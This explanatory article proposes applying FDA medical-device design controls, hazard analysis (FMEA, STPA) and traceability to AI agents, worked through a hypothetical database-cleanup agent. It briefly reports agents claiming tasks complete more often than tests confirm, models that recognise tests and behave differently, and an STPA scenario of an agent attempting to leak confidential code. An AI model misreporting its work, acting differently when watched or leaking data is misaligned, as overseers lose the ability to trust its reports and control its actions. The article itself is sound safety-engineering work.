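# Medical device design controls applied to AI agents

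## Medical device design controls and the proposal to apply them to AI agents

Design controls are the steps that medical device makers must legally follow when designing a product. The maker writes down what the product has to do, works out how it could hurt someone, reviews the design, tests it against the written requirements, tries it in real use, controls every later change and keeps the records. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces these rules, which grew out of a series of 1980s recalls in which faulty design played a large part. Researchers have proposed applying the same steps to AI systems, most recently to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

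### What an agent is and why its mistakes cost more

An agent is an AI system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. Each action, such as deleting a file or sending an email, is a tool call. Most agents run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that often comes from another company, and the agent's developer adds instructions, tools and permissions around it. The model works in a loop in which it reads the current state, picks a tool call, receives the result and decides what to do next. It sometimes saves notes to a memory or passes part of the job to another agent. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers on validating such systems, points out that an agent's behaviour comes from how these parts work together over a whole run, so no single part explains it.

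If a chatbot wrongly says a database is unused, the company loses nothing unless someone believes the answer and acts on it. Now suppose the company runs a storage-cleanup agent 500 times a week to find and delete unused databases. The agent could make the same mistake and delete a database that is still in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ability to act, with direct effects on connected systems, as what separates agents from earlier generative AI.

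*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three features that affect how much harm could result if people lost control of an AI system: how critical the systems around it are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. The same features determine what the storage-cleanup agent could destroy. People set them before the first run, largely in ordinary configuration files and access lists, so a design process can address them.

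### The design control sequence

The FDA's *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) explains the sequence step by step. A catheter, a thin flexible tube that goes into the body, is simple enough to follow through every step. The bending test below is the FDA's example, and the other details about the catheter are illustrative.

Design starts from what users and patients need, which in this example is a catheter that a nurse can thread round a bend without cracking it. The maker also draws up a plan setting out who is responsible for what. The maker then turns the need into requirements, which device rules call design inputs. The FDA puts the most weight on this step. "Must withstand repeated flexing" is too vague, because two engineers could test for it in different ways and disagree about the result. In the FDA's better version, the tester winds the catheter into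 a coil 50 mm across and straightens it, fifty times, and looks for cracks or deformity. For a complex device, this step can take thirty per cent of the project's time.

The designers turn the requirements into design outputs, which include drawings, material specifications, assembly instructions and source code if the device has software. They hold design reviews at planned points. Everyone with a stake in the stage being reviewed sends a representative, and at least one reviewer must have no direct responsibility for the work. The guidance describes a small manufacturer whose advisory surgeons all thought a new design was terrific. Two operating-room nurses then joined the final review and disliked several features. The manufacturer had consulted the surgeons, who were its customers, but not the nurses, who were the main users.

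The next step is verification, which the FDA defines as "confirmation by examination and provision of objective evidence that specified requirements have been fulfilled". For the catheter, somebody coils and straightens it fifty times and records the method, the date, the result and their own name. Validation then checks whether a product built to those specifications meets the users' needs. The maker has nurses use catheters from the production line, or their equivalent, in real or simulated procedures. A catheter can pass verification and still fail validation because the requirement itself was wrong. For example, the bends in a real patient may be tighter than 50 mm, or the tube may soften at body temperature and buckle. The FDA illustrates the difference with fire alarms in a building. Verification establishes that there is an alarm within 50 metres of every spot, and validation establishes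 that people can hear it.

Design transfer then turns the approved design into production specifications that a factory can follow repeatedly. Any later change, however small, has to go back through documentation, testing, review and approval before it takes effect. One manufacturer found that moisture was making a valve stick in its ventilators and fixed this with a slightly heavier disc. Because the change was minor, the firm tested it only lightly. In production, the heavier disc began to force the valve's cage apart, which was a more serious failure than the sticking and led to a safety recall.

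Last, the design history file collects or points to the records of all these steps. An inspector who was not there can use it to establish what the maker decided and tested, and who signed.

### Where the rules came from

In the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, Congress gave the FDA authority over how firms manufacture devices. The FDA's 1978 rules covered manufacture, packing, storage and installation but not design, so a firm could follow all of them and still make a badly designed device.

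In January 1990 the FDA published a study of device recalls from October 1983 to September 1989. It attributed about 44 per cent of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls to design errors. The affected devices ranged from patient chair lifts to pacemakers. According to the preamble to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP); Final Rule* (1996), a later study of recalls from the fiscal years 1983 to 1991 attributed over 90 per cent of software-related device failures to design errors, generally a failure to validate the software before routine production.

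The FDA wrote that adequate design controls "may have" prevented the problems counted in the 44 per cent figure. This is a judgement about past failures, so the figure is the share of problems that design controls might address, not the share they would prevent. It is easily confused with the 45 to 50 per cent given in the FDA's *Human Factors Implications of the New GMP Rule*, which is a share of all device recalls from 1985 to 1989.

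Congress responded to the findings within the year by passing the Safe Medical Devices Act of 28 November 1990, which let the FDA add design controls to its manufacturing rules. After six years of drafts and consultation, the agency issued the Quality System Regulation on 7 October 1996. The regulation came into force on 1 June 1997, but the FDA gave firms another year before it began enforcing the design control section.

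That regulation lasted until 2 February 2026. Its replacement, which the FDA (2024) had issued two years earlier, incorporates the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, an international standard, in place of most of the FDA's own text. The agency judged the two sets of requirements substantially similar overall, and made the change mainly so that firms selling in several countries would not have to comply with both. The logic of the sequence above therefore still holds, although the 1996 wording is no longer law.

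Three standards now cover most of medical device design control. ISO 13485 governs the quality management system, which comprises the procedures, responsibilities and records an organisation uses to design, make and service devices. ISO 14971 governs risk management across a device's life. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) divides this into identifying hazards, estimating and evaluating the risks, controlling them and monitoring the risk that remains. IEC 62304 governs the life cycle of device software from planning to maintenance. *A Review of AI Life Cycle related Standards to Address AIeMD* explains that the standard lets the maker choose the development model but sets the required tasks according to the software's safety class.

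### The proposal for agents

The idea of applying design controls to AI predates current agents. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) designed a procedure for auditing AI systems inside a company before launch, drawing on the device industry's design controls, statements of intended use and design history files. They were mainly concerned with social harm, such as face-analysis software that makes more errors on darker-skinned women. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for agents in drug development and clinical trials, lists eight controls that a firm needs before it starts testing an agent's behaviour, including verification and validation, traceability, and change control.

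Three of the device maker's controls matter most here. Traceability links each requirement to the related hazards, risk controls, design elements and tests, usually in a table called a traceability matrix. Hazard analysis at design time means working out, before anyone builds the product, how it could cause harm. Documented verification means testing the product against its written requirements and keeping the evidence.

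For the storage-cleanup agent, the developer might write a requirement that it delete no database still in use and label it REQ-1. HAZ-1 would be the matching hazard, the loss of live data. RC-1 would be a measure that makes the loss less likely or less severe, and TEST-1 the test that checks it. The labels look like clerical work, but they let a reviewer start from any one of the four and look for the other three. If HAZ-1 leads to no test, the gap is visible before the agent has touched a database. (The word has a second meaning in this field. In *VITAL* "traceability" is the ability to reconstruct what an agent did from logs of its inputs, tool calls and versions, which helps chiefly after something has gone wrong.)

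The timing of risk analysis matters as much as the linking. The FDA describes an X-ray system that used software to control exposure. Late in development, a risk analysis found several ways the system could overexpose a patient, and by then the only remedy was an expensive, independent back-up timer. A developer who considers an AI agent's deletion rights only after connecting it to live databases is in much the same position, except that nothing requires the developer to do a risk analysis, even at that late stage.

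Most agents are not medical devices. American law defines a device by its maker's intended use, broadly to diagnose, treat or prevent disease or to affect the body's structure or function. An agent that deletes databases, writes code or books flights falls outside this definition, so the FDA does not require its developer to keep a design history file. Much health software is not covered either. On 6 January 2026, the FDA relaxed its device requirements for tools that support clinical decisions. *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) says the change affects many generative AI tools. A discussion paper that the agency released in August proposes no change of policy, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Outside medicine, the safety report by Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management by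 AI developers was still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law.

Design controls would therefore apply to most agents only if developers chose them, customers required them by contract or legislators passed a new law. Experience with medical devices is limited evidence of how well voluntary controls would work, because device makers keep their files knowing that an inspector may ask to see them, while a company that adopts the controls on its own faces no such inspection.

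### Whether the controls would transfer

The best reason for optimism is that preventing many agent failures may not require new science. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and it calls for research into why organisations fail to apply the safeguards they have. Design controls are a remedy for that kind of failure because they require one person to record that the product needs a safeguard and another to check that it is there. If the FDA's account of medical device software recalls is right, the device industry had a similar problem in the 1980s, since firms were mostly failing to validate software before they shipped it.

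The support is weaker than the executive summary suggests. The summary refers to "many" incidents, but the chapter behind it refers to "some" incidents that established methods "likely" could have prevented. The methods it names are prompting, fine-tuning, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring. It is a reasonable inference, but still an inference, that a traceability matrix would have led anyone to use them.

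Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who study medical AI and think the device rules fit even that badly. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, calls it a category error to classify medical AI as a device, because a machine-learned model is a statistical construct and the 1976 law was written for physical objects. Kim's main evidence is that 96 per cent of more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This is a serious criticism of the FDA's premarket review, but it applies much less to design controls, which the maker carries out before that review. A developer can adopt design controls without adopting 510(k).

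Two other objections do apply to the controls themselves. First, Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard argue that nobody could evaluate every possible interaction with a generative AI tool before approval (reported in Craven 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). They would oversee such tools more as society oversees clinicians, with examinations, supervised practice and recertification. Second, device rules work best when one manufacturer makes one narrow tool. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* notes that one company may build a generative AI product's foundation, a second fine-tune it and others add plug-ins. A traceability matrix that stops at another company's model leaves out a large part of the product. Raji and colleagues described a version of this problem in 2020, writing that the meaning of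 a model's weights, the learned numbers inside it, is hard to interpret, let alone relate to system requirements.

Mirto and colleagues list five mismatches between classical software testing and agents, and these are the strongest technical case for doubt. The table compares the catheter and the storage-cleanup agent on each one.

| What classical testing assumes | The catheter | The storage-cleanup agent |
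|---|---|---|
| The same test gives the same result | A sound tube survives the coil test again and again | The model may take a different route from the same starting point |
| Tests of the parts, and of a limited set of interactions, support claims about the whole | Tube and connector have few ways to interact | Model, memory and deletion tool can each work and still combine into a wrong deletion |
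| Requirements can be explicit | 50 mm, fifty times | "Unused" depends on the company and the time of year |
| A test set-up can stand in for real conditions | A bench can reproduce the bending | Databases, outside services and people's requests keep changing |
| Correctness at release is enough | The design stays as it was | Stored memory and model updates can shift behaviour |

The list is based on how agents work, not on measurements of how often tests miss their failures, and Mirto and colleagues hold that established testing practice is still necessary but needs extending. Even so, the first row alone makes a test record weaker evidence. If the storage-cleanup agent deletes a live database once in a thousand runs, fifty test runs would probably all come out clean, but at 500 runs a week the company would lose a database about every two weeks. Unlike a catheter, a model may also recognize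 that it is being tested. According to the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, this has become more common, so a well-documented pass may reflect how the model behaves when it detects a test.

These doubts apply most to verifying what the model will do. They apply much less to hazard analysis, or to checks on permissions and access, which test ordinary software that either blocks a deletion or allows it. Requirements lie somewhere between. The FDA wants each requirement to be objectively testable, so the developer of the storage-cleanup agent has to define "unused". A database that nobody has opened for eleven months may be unneeded, or it may hold figures that the accounts department uses every December. If the developer defines "unused" as ninety days without a query, the agent can pass every test based on that definition and still delete the figures the department needs.

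## Stating what an agent is for and what it must do

A device maker first writes down the product's intended use: who will use it, where and for what, and which uses are off limits. The maker then sets the requirements. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) states that a maker cannot validate software without setting and documenting its requirements beforehand.

### The intended-use statement

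A conversational agent's intended use can be stated narrowly, as it is for UpDoc, an app that helps people with diabetes manage their insulin. Patients report their blood glucose, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app replies with insulin instructions. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the product, it is a prescription device for adults with type 2 diabetes to use at home or in healthcare settings. Patients with type 1 diabetes should not use it. A clinician sets the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses and the rules for adjusting them, and the software computes each instruction from that plan. Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, describes the product, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a fixed protocol with a conversational interface.

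The storage-cleanup agent has five tools. It can list the company's databases, read their usage records, take a snapshot (a full copy of a database at one moment), delete a database and send a message to an employee. Its intended-use statement might read:

> The infrastructure team uses this agent to find and delete company databases that nobody needs anymore. The agent works only in the company's cloud account. It may list databases, read usage records, take snapshots, message owners, and delete databases that meet the written requirements. It is not for databases that hold customer orders or payments, backups, or anything the company must keep for a court case.

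The delete tool would work just as well on the payments database, so the last sentence gives the developer a reason to withhold access to that database.

The developer should also ask whether the job needs an agent at all. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes that teams answer this in writing before they choose a design. An agent is a good candidate when nobody can fix the steps in advance, the material is unstructured and the work crosses several systems. The team must also be able to check progress, limit the harm and name a measurable advantage over something simpler. One of the paper's two worked examples, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges, passes, and it would have to cut discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20 per cent over 90 patient episodes. The other, an agent that comments on programmers' code, fails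 four of the six criteria, and the paper recommends a single prompted model instead.

The storage-cleanup agent is a borderline case for using an agent. A scheduled script with no language model could delete every database that has had no connection for a month. The agent helps when the work involves reading, such as working out from a project's notes that it has ended, or interpreting an owner's reply that finance might still want the database. Arora and colleagues also rule out agents for irreversible or high-stakes actions, and deletion is irreversible unless somebody has kept a copy. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude their own hospital example, which they accept because a clinician signs off before anything becomes final. They developed the criteria with two senior practitioners and have not yet tried them on real projects.

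### From a vague instruction to a testable requirement

Suppose the developer's first draft says "use tools safely", which is as vague as "must withstand repeated flexing" was for the catheter. The developer can fix this by repeatedly asking what the phrase means until the answer contains something measurable. In the FDA's 1997 guidance, "AC-powered" first becomes "operable from AC power in North America, Europe, and Japan", which is still too vague. The requirement for North America then becomes 108 to 132 volts, or 95 to 132 for a critical device that has to keep working when the supply voltage drops.

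The same questioning works on "use tools safely". The delete tool can do the most damage, and a deletion is unsafe if it destroys data somebody still uses. The plainest sign of use is a recent connection to the database. The developer then has to decide how recent, and the result is REQ-1: never delete a database that has had a connection in the past 30 days. Two testers with the same connection log would now agree on whether a deletion violated the requirement.

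| Label | Requirement | What a tester would examine |
|---|---|---|
| REQ-1 | Never delete a database that has had a connection in the past 30 days | The connection log at the moment of each deletion |
| REQ-2 | Take a snapshot before every deletion and keep it for 90 days | The snapshot's creation and expiry dates |
| REQ-3 | Message the registered owner at least seven days before deleting, and leave the database alone if the owner objects | The message log and the owner's reply |
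| REQ-4 | Stop and refer the case to the infrastructure team if usage records are incomplete or the database has no registered owner | Runs in which the tester has removed the records or the owner's name |
| REQ-5 | Identify at least a set percentage (to be determined) of the databases that two administrators independently judge unused | The administrators' list beside the agent's |

REQ-5 is needed because an agent that referred every database to the infrastructure team would meet the other four requirements but be useless. REQ-5 can lack a number at this stage. The FDA lets device manufacturers state the form of a requirement and mark its value "to be determined", so that reviewers can see the gap and follow it up.

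The 30 days in REQ-1 match a commercial tool. Google Cloud's *Identify idle Cloud SQL instances* describes a service that examines the past 30 days of activity, skips databases younger than that and flags idle ones. The service only makes recommendations, and Google tells customers to investigate each one, because a database may be idle on purpose, and to make a backup before deleting anything. Thirty days of inactivity is therefore a reasonable prompt to ask about a database but a weaker reason to delete it. A database that the accounts department opens only in December would meet the 30-day test in REQ-1 for most of the year. REQ-3 should catch that case, provided the owner reads the message. Because an owner on leave may not reply, and REQ-3 treats no reply as consent, a cautious developer would require explicit approval.

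Even a one-line rule like REQ-1 needs careful reading. The 30 days have to be counted back from the deletion, because if the agent checks the log on Monday and deletes on Friday, somebody may have connected on Wednesday. An automatic health check that connects every minute would also prevent the agent from ever deleting an unused database. That error is on the safe side, but it will tempt the developer to exempt health checks. The exemption then belongs in the requirement, where a reviewer can question it. The FDA recommends formally reviewing the requirements for this kind of problem before extensive design work starts.

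### Narrow and general-purpose agents

The storage-cleanup agent has one job, so its developer can list what it must do. A general-purpose agent, such as an assistant with access to a company's email, files and cloud account, does whatever tasks its users ask, and nobody can list those tasks in advance.

The main argument for a narrow agent is that a developer can test it against its job. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices accepted that testing every conceivable input may be unreasonable. The agency wants makers to evaluate each device for its specific intended use instead, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). A narrow agent can also work with fewer permissions. The underlying model need not be narrow. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled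 Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA expects makers to evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model alone. The agency made a similar point in 2002, when it noted that purchased software may have many capabilities of which the device needs only a few.

A drawback of narrow intended-use statements is that much of an agent's value lies in jobs that nobody wrote down. A company with forty small chores would need forty statements, and most of the chores would never get one. Arora and colleagues' best reason for using an agent is also that nobody can predict the steps, so the more completely a developer can specify a job, the stronger the case for an ordinary script. Developers can resolve this tension by leaving the steps open but restricting the actions, as UpDoc does by letting patients talk freely while a fixed calculation sets the dose. Some researchers would rather change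 the regulations. EKFZ for Digital Health's *Researchers present regulatory solutions for safe implementation of AI in medicine* summarises a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article in which Freyer and colleagues describe a growing mismatch between autonomous agents and device regulation, and propose new regulatory approaches to close it.

The maker of a general agent can still specify a good deal, mostly about what the agent has authority to do. *4D-ARE* (2026), a paper on requirements for language-model agents, argues that "must not do" rules should be primary constraints, whereas older methods treated obstacles as exceptions. Arora and colleagues sort actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose and those it may never take. Their hospital agent reads charts and compares medication lists by itself, drafts discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, and never signs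 a discharge order. They also want written stop conditions, such as a deadline or a maximum number of attempts, and regard the lack of them as a common source of runaway behaviour. Their hospital agent stops if chart data are still missing after two hours.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that when an agent has to ask permission, its request describe the real effect of the action, for example by naming an email's recipients and attachment, because the user learns very little from a bare "continue?"

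A general office assistant could therefore be required not to permanently delete stored data until a person has confirmed a message naming that data. A tester can check this without knowing what the user wanted. But the requirement is much cruder than REQ-1. The assistant must interrupt the user even for a scratch file, and it can still delete a live database if the user confirms without reading the message. The assistant's maker cannot write REQ-1 because it doesn't know whether a customer has any databases. A customer who uses the assistant for storage cleanup can write it, and has then taken on the job of specifying a narrow agent, probably without realizing it.

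### What research offers on requirements

Developers will find few established methods for stating an agent's requirements. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 355 papers on building agents and found that 26 dealt with requirements, the fewest for any stage of development, while 215 dealt with testing. These counts exclude 1,043 eligible preprints for which they found no evidence of publication, so newer work may be under-represented.

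Most of the detailed methods Ge and colleagues found enforce a requirement that somebody has already supplied. One wrapper around an agent's tools blocks a staff bonus until the request names the employee, the amount and the justification. Another program monitors the order of events, such as whether approval came before a large transaction. Fewer methods help a developer work out what the requirements should be. In one case, researchers interviewed six employees about a planned human-resources chatbot and turned concern about unreliable answers into a requirement that the chatbot cite checkable sources and decline to answer when it had none. The interviews produced usable requirements, but nobody has compared this method with any other or shown how complete the resulting list was. Ge and colleagues found even less on how people with conflicting needs agree on requirements, or how to revise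 requirements without breaking behaviour that users had already accepted.

### The missing-requirements objection

The same gap exists in medicine. The FDA contemplates acceptance criteria in its discussion paper, meaning thresholds a product must reach to pass, which the maker fixes before testing. Lenz (2026), in the FDA Law Blog article *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that these criteria should come from the design inputs, and that the FDA does not discuss how to construct design inputs for a generative AI device whose outputs vary. Lenz thinks the FDA should arguably have addressed this question before discussing risk or assessment.

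The objection is hardest to answer for products whose output is advice. A chatbot can use thousands of different wordings to tell a patient that chest pain needs urgent care, and it takes a clinician to judge whether a given reply was adequate. The FDA's paper raises the possibility of comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or a median clinician. Even with that benchmark, the maker has to decide which questions the device must handle and how well.

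Rules about actions are easier to write. An agent deletes a database by sending a structured command that names the tool and the target. A developer can check whether the target had a connection in the past 30 days without knowing how the model arrived at the command. REQ-1 to REQ-4 are therefore ordinary design inputs, and a developer can write them with methods that the FDA described in 1997. UpDoc's maker set similarly precise requirements for future changes to the app. The dose calculation must stay deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose, and readings imported from other sources must exactly match manually entered values. The FDA's public summary gives no comparably precise criterion for how well the app interprets what a patient tells it, although the full submission may contain one.

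Rules on actions answer only part of the objection. REQ-5 concerns the agent's judgement, and its threshold is still blank. Messages are a harder case because they are both actions and answers. The storage-cleanup agent could write to a database's owner a week before deleting it, as REQ-3 requires, but wrongly describe the database as a duplicate. If the owner doesn't object, the agent could then take its snapshot and delete the only live copy without breaking any rule on actions. The developer could add a requirement that messages contain only facts copied from the usage records. A program could then check some of the answer, but the message would be less helpful.

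Putting a requirement in an agent's prompt also does not guarantee that the agent will meet it. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) extracted 509 directions from the instructions for 87 tasks and checked whether agents built on seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, carried them out. The agents satisfied between 79.6 and 86.4 per cent of the directions. These figures do not estimate how often an agent would break REQ-1, because most tasks involved producing files or using tools, and a language model extracted the directions. The system that Li and colleagues built in response enforces only the requirements it can reliably check, and leaves ambiguous or subjective ones as advice to the agent. They also found that agents declared tasks complete 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than the official tests confirmed. A tester checking REQ-2 should therefore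 look for the snapshot in the storage system rather than rely on the agent's report that it took one.

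## Analysing hazards before the agent is built

REQ-1 to REQ-5 cover dangers the developer of the storage-cleanup agent already had in mind. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ones the developer has missed, and it often leads to new requirements. Device makers follow ISO 14971 for the overall procedure, but they need a more specific method to find the hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts work out how each part of the product could fail. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they examine the commands that people and programs give and identify when each would be dangerous.

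### The ISO 14971 procedure

In ISO 14971, a hazard is a potential source of harm. A sequence of events that exposes a person or thing to the hazard creates a hazardous situation, which may then lead to harm. The table traces these stages for an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate, and for the storage-cleanup agent.

| Stage | Infusion pump | Storage-cleanup agent |
|---|---|---|
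| Hazard | A drug that is dangerous in large doses | HAZ-1: deletion of a database in use |
| Sequence of events | A nurse in a hurry enters 50 instead of 5 | The usage records load only in part, and the agent takes the gap for inactivity |
| Hazardous situation | The pump is delivering ten times the intended dose | The accounts department depends on a database that no longer exists |
| Harm | The patient stops breathing | The company loses a year's invoices |

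The company then estimates the risk, which combines the severity of the harm with its probability. One wrongful deletion in 1,000 runs, the rate assumed earlier, comes to 26 a year. The company compares this estimate with a limit it set beforehand. Few companies would accept 26 a year, so the company adds a risk control. If the agent takes a snapshot before every deletion, as REQ-2 requires, staff can restore the data after most mistakes. If one snapshot in 200 is unusable, permanent loss falls to 26 ÷ 200 = 0.13 a year, or about once in eight years. The risk that remains after the control, called the residual risk, is 26 interruptions a year and a rare permanent loss. The company has to decide whether to accept it.

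The calculation assumes that snapshots fail independently of wrongful deletions. An overloaded storage system could cut the usage records short and corrupt the snapshot at the same time, which would make permanent loss much more frequent. The control also creates a new risk, because a snapshot keeps any personal data from the database for another 90 days.

Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* that the standard requires makers to verify their risk controls, assess the residual risk and use information from production and from use after release. They also note that the same technical failure in an infusion pump can matter more or less depending on the patient. Similarly, the storage-cleanup agent does little damage if it deletes a spare copy of some test data but a great deal if it deletes the only payroll records, so a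 single severity score for "wrongful deletion" would hide the difference.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

An FMEA starts from a system's smallest parts and works upwards. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes five steps. Analysts divide the system into parts, record each part's function, list the ways each part could fail with the causes and effects, score each failure, and propose measures against the failures that matter most.

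The usual score is the risk priority number. Analysts rate severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings. An FMEA of the storage-cleanup agent might include these rows, with illustrative scores out of 5:

| Part | How it could fail | Effect | Severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage-record tool | Returns only part of the log | The agent takes an active database for an idle one (HAZ-1) | 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 |
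| Messaging tool | Writes to an owner who has left the company | Nobody objects and the agent goes ahead (HAZ-1) | 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 |
| Language model | Reads "finance might still want it" as consent | The agent deletes the database (HAZ-1) | 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 |
| Snapshot tool | Reports success without saving a copy | A wrongful deletion becomes permanent | 5 × 1 × 5 = 25 |

The developer would deal with the usage-record tool first. The table is useful even without the scores because it shows three separate ways HAZ-1 could happen, and a developer who considered only the language model would have missed two of them.

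### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Some accidents happen even though every part works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes car ferries in Washington state that came to a standstill because rental cars on board would not start. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, and the ferry crossing triggered it.

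STPA is meant to catch problems like this, and it has four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could cause them and the boundary of the system.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back.
3. They look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would create a hazard in some circumstances.
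4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain why somebody or something might give an unsafe command, or why a safe one might have no effect.

STPA and ISO 14971 define "hazard" differently. Under ISO 14971, the drug in an infusion pump is a hazard, and the maker can't remove it without defeating the purpose of the pump. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that designers can forbid and that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. HAZ-1 then becomes the state in which the agent has deleted a database that people still need, and reversing it gives the constraint that the agent must not delete such a database. A team that uses both methods should record which meaning it intends. Otherwise one analyst may list the agent's permission to delete as the hazard, while another lists the missing database.

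For the third step, *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the agent's delete command.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for the delete command |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command causes a hazard | The company keeps personal data after the date by which it promised to erase it |
| Giving the command causes a hazard | The agent deletes a database that somebody used yesterday |
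| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent deletes the database before the snapshot is complete |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The deletion of several linked databases halts halfway and leaves the rest unusable |

The analysts ask the same four questions about every other command in the diagram, including the storage system's automatic command to erase each snapshot after 90 days. That command could come too early for the database that the accounts department opens only in December. In February the agent finds no connections to the database in the past 30 days and messages the owner, who is on leave. A week later the agent takes a snapshot and deletes the database. In May the storage system erases the snapshot on schedule, so the figures are gone when the accounts department looks for them in December.

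REQ-1 to REQ-4 all held, and no part failed. The snapshot row of an FMEA covers ways the snapshot tool could malfunction, but erasing a copy on day 90 is what the tool should do. Analysts using STPA find the problem through the timing question and then look for its cause. The 90-day rule depends on the assumption that anyone who needs the data will notice it is missing within 90 days, and nothing in the design tests that assumption. The developer could keep snapshots for thirteen months, which would mean storing personal data for longer, or have a person approve the final erasure. A thoughtful FMEA team might also spot the problem, but the part-by-part procedure would not prompt them to look for it.

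### From a hazard to an enforceable rule

A hazard analysis is of little use if it only produces a list of hazards. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to start from the possible losses involving one agent and derive rules that software could enforce. The agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar, and its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. In the example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when they already have a work meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and, without any attacker being involved, reveals details of the medical appointment.

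Doshi and colleagues begin with the stakeholders, including people who never use the agent, such as the others invited to a meeting. They write down what each group values and reverse it to get a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. The other attendees value prompt notice, so another is late news of a change. They then ask what the agent could do to cause each loss and decide which losses are serious enough to need a requirement. Two requirements result, which have no connection with the storage-cleanup agent's REQ-1 and REQ-2:

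- **REQ1:** Emails about an event contain only its essential details, and include private information only if the user has explicitly authorised it.
- **REQ2:** Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly tells all the other attendees.

A model could interpret "essential" or "promptly" in many ways, so Doshi and colleagues rewrite each requirement as a specification that a program can check. SPEC1 makes all details of an event private from everyone not attending it, and anything derived from those details must be at least as private. No email may contain data that is private from its recipient. SPEC2 requires the agent to send each attendee one email immediately after every change to an event.

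A program outside the model would intercept every tool call and apply these specifications in four tiers:

| Tier | Effect | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Forbids an action outright | Private data may not go into an email |
| Mustlist | Makes an action compulsory | Each attendee gets an email after a change |
| Allowlist | Lets an action through without asking | The first such email to each attendee needs no approval |
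| Confirmation | Asks the user | The user decides whether to include private information |

The program can apply SPEC1 only if it can identify private data. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, to require labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data are and how far to trust its output. An "unsure" label could trigger a question to the user. They also suggest a stricter policy that blocks all email once the agent has listed the user's events. Taken literally, this policy would block the notices that SPEC2 requires, because the agent has to list events to find a clash. Developers therefore need to repeat the analysis after adding a control.

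Doshi and colleagues checked the design by describing it in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in logic. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps, up to a set size, for one that breaks a rule. Without the policies, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email, but with them it found none. The agent could still create an event, reschedule it and notify the participants with the policies in place.

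Doshi and colleagues checked a small logical model, without using a language model or a calendar. The check assumed that the labels were correct, so an appointment wrongly labelled "public" would still leak. The search would also miss any leak that needed more steps than the limit. They have yet to build the program that intercepts tool calls or try the approach on real tools, and they did not test whether another team would identify the same losses.

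### Hazard analysis inside AI companies

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a research agent used inside an AI company, with access to the company's confidential code. The analysis started from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Mylius listed six losses, focused on the loss of intellectual property, and traced four unsafe control actions to their possible causes. Two of the resulting scenarios involve problems that testing the model alone would not reveal. In one, staff detect an attempted leak but delay shutting the agent down because managers want the research finished. In the other, a command to clear the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and nobody checks whether it worked.

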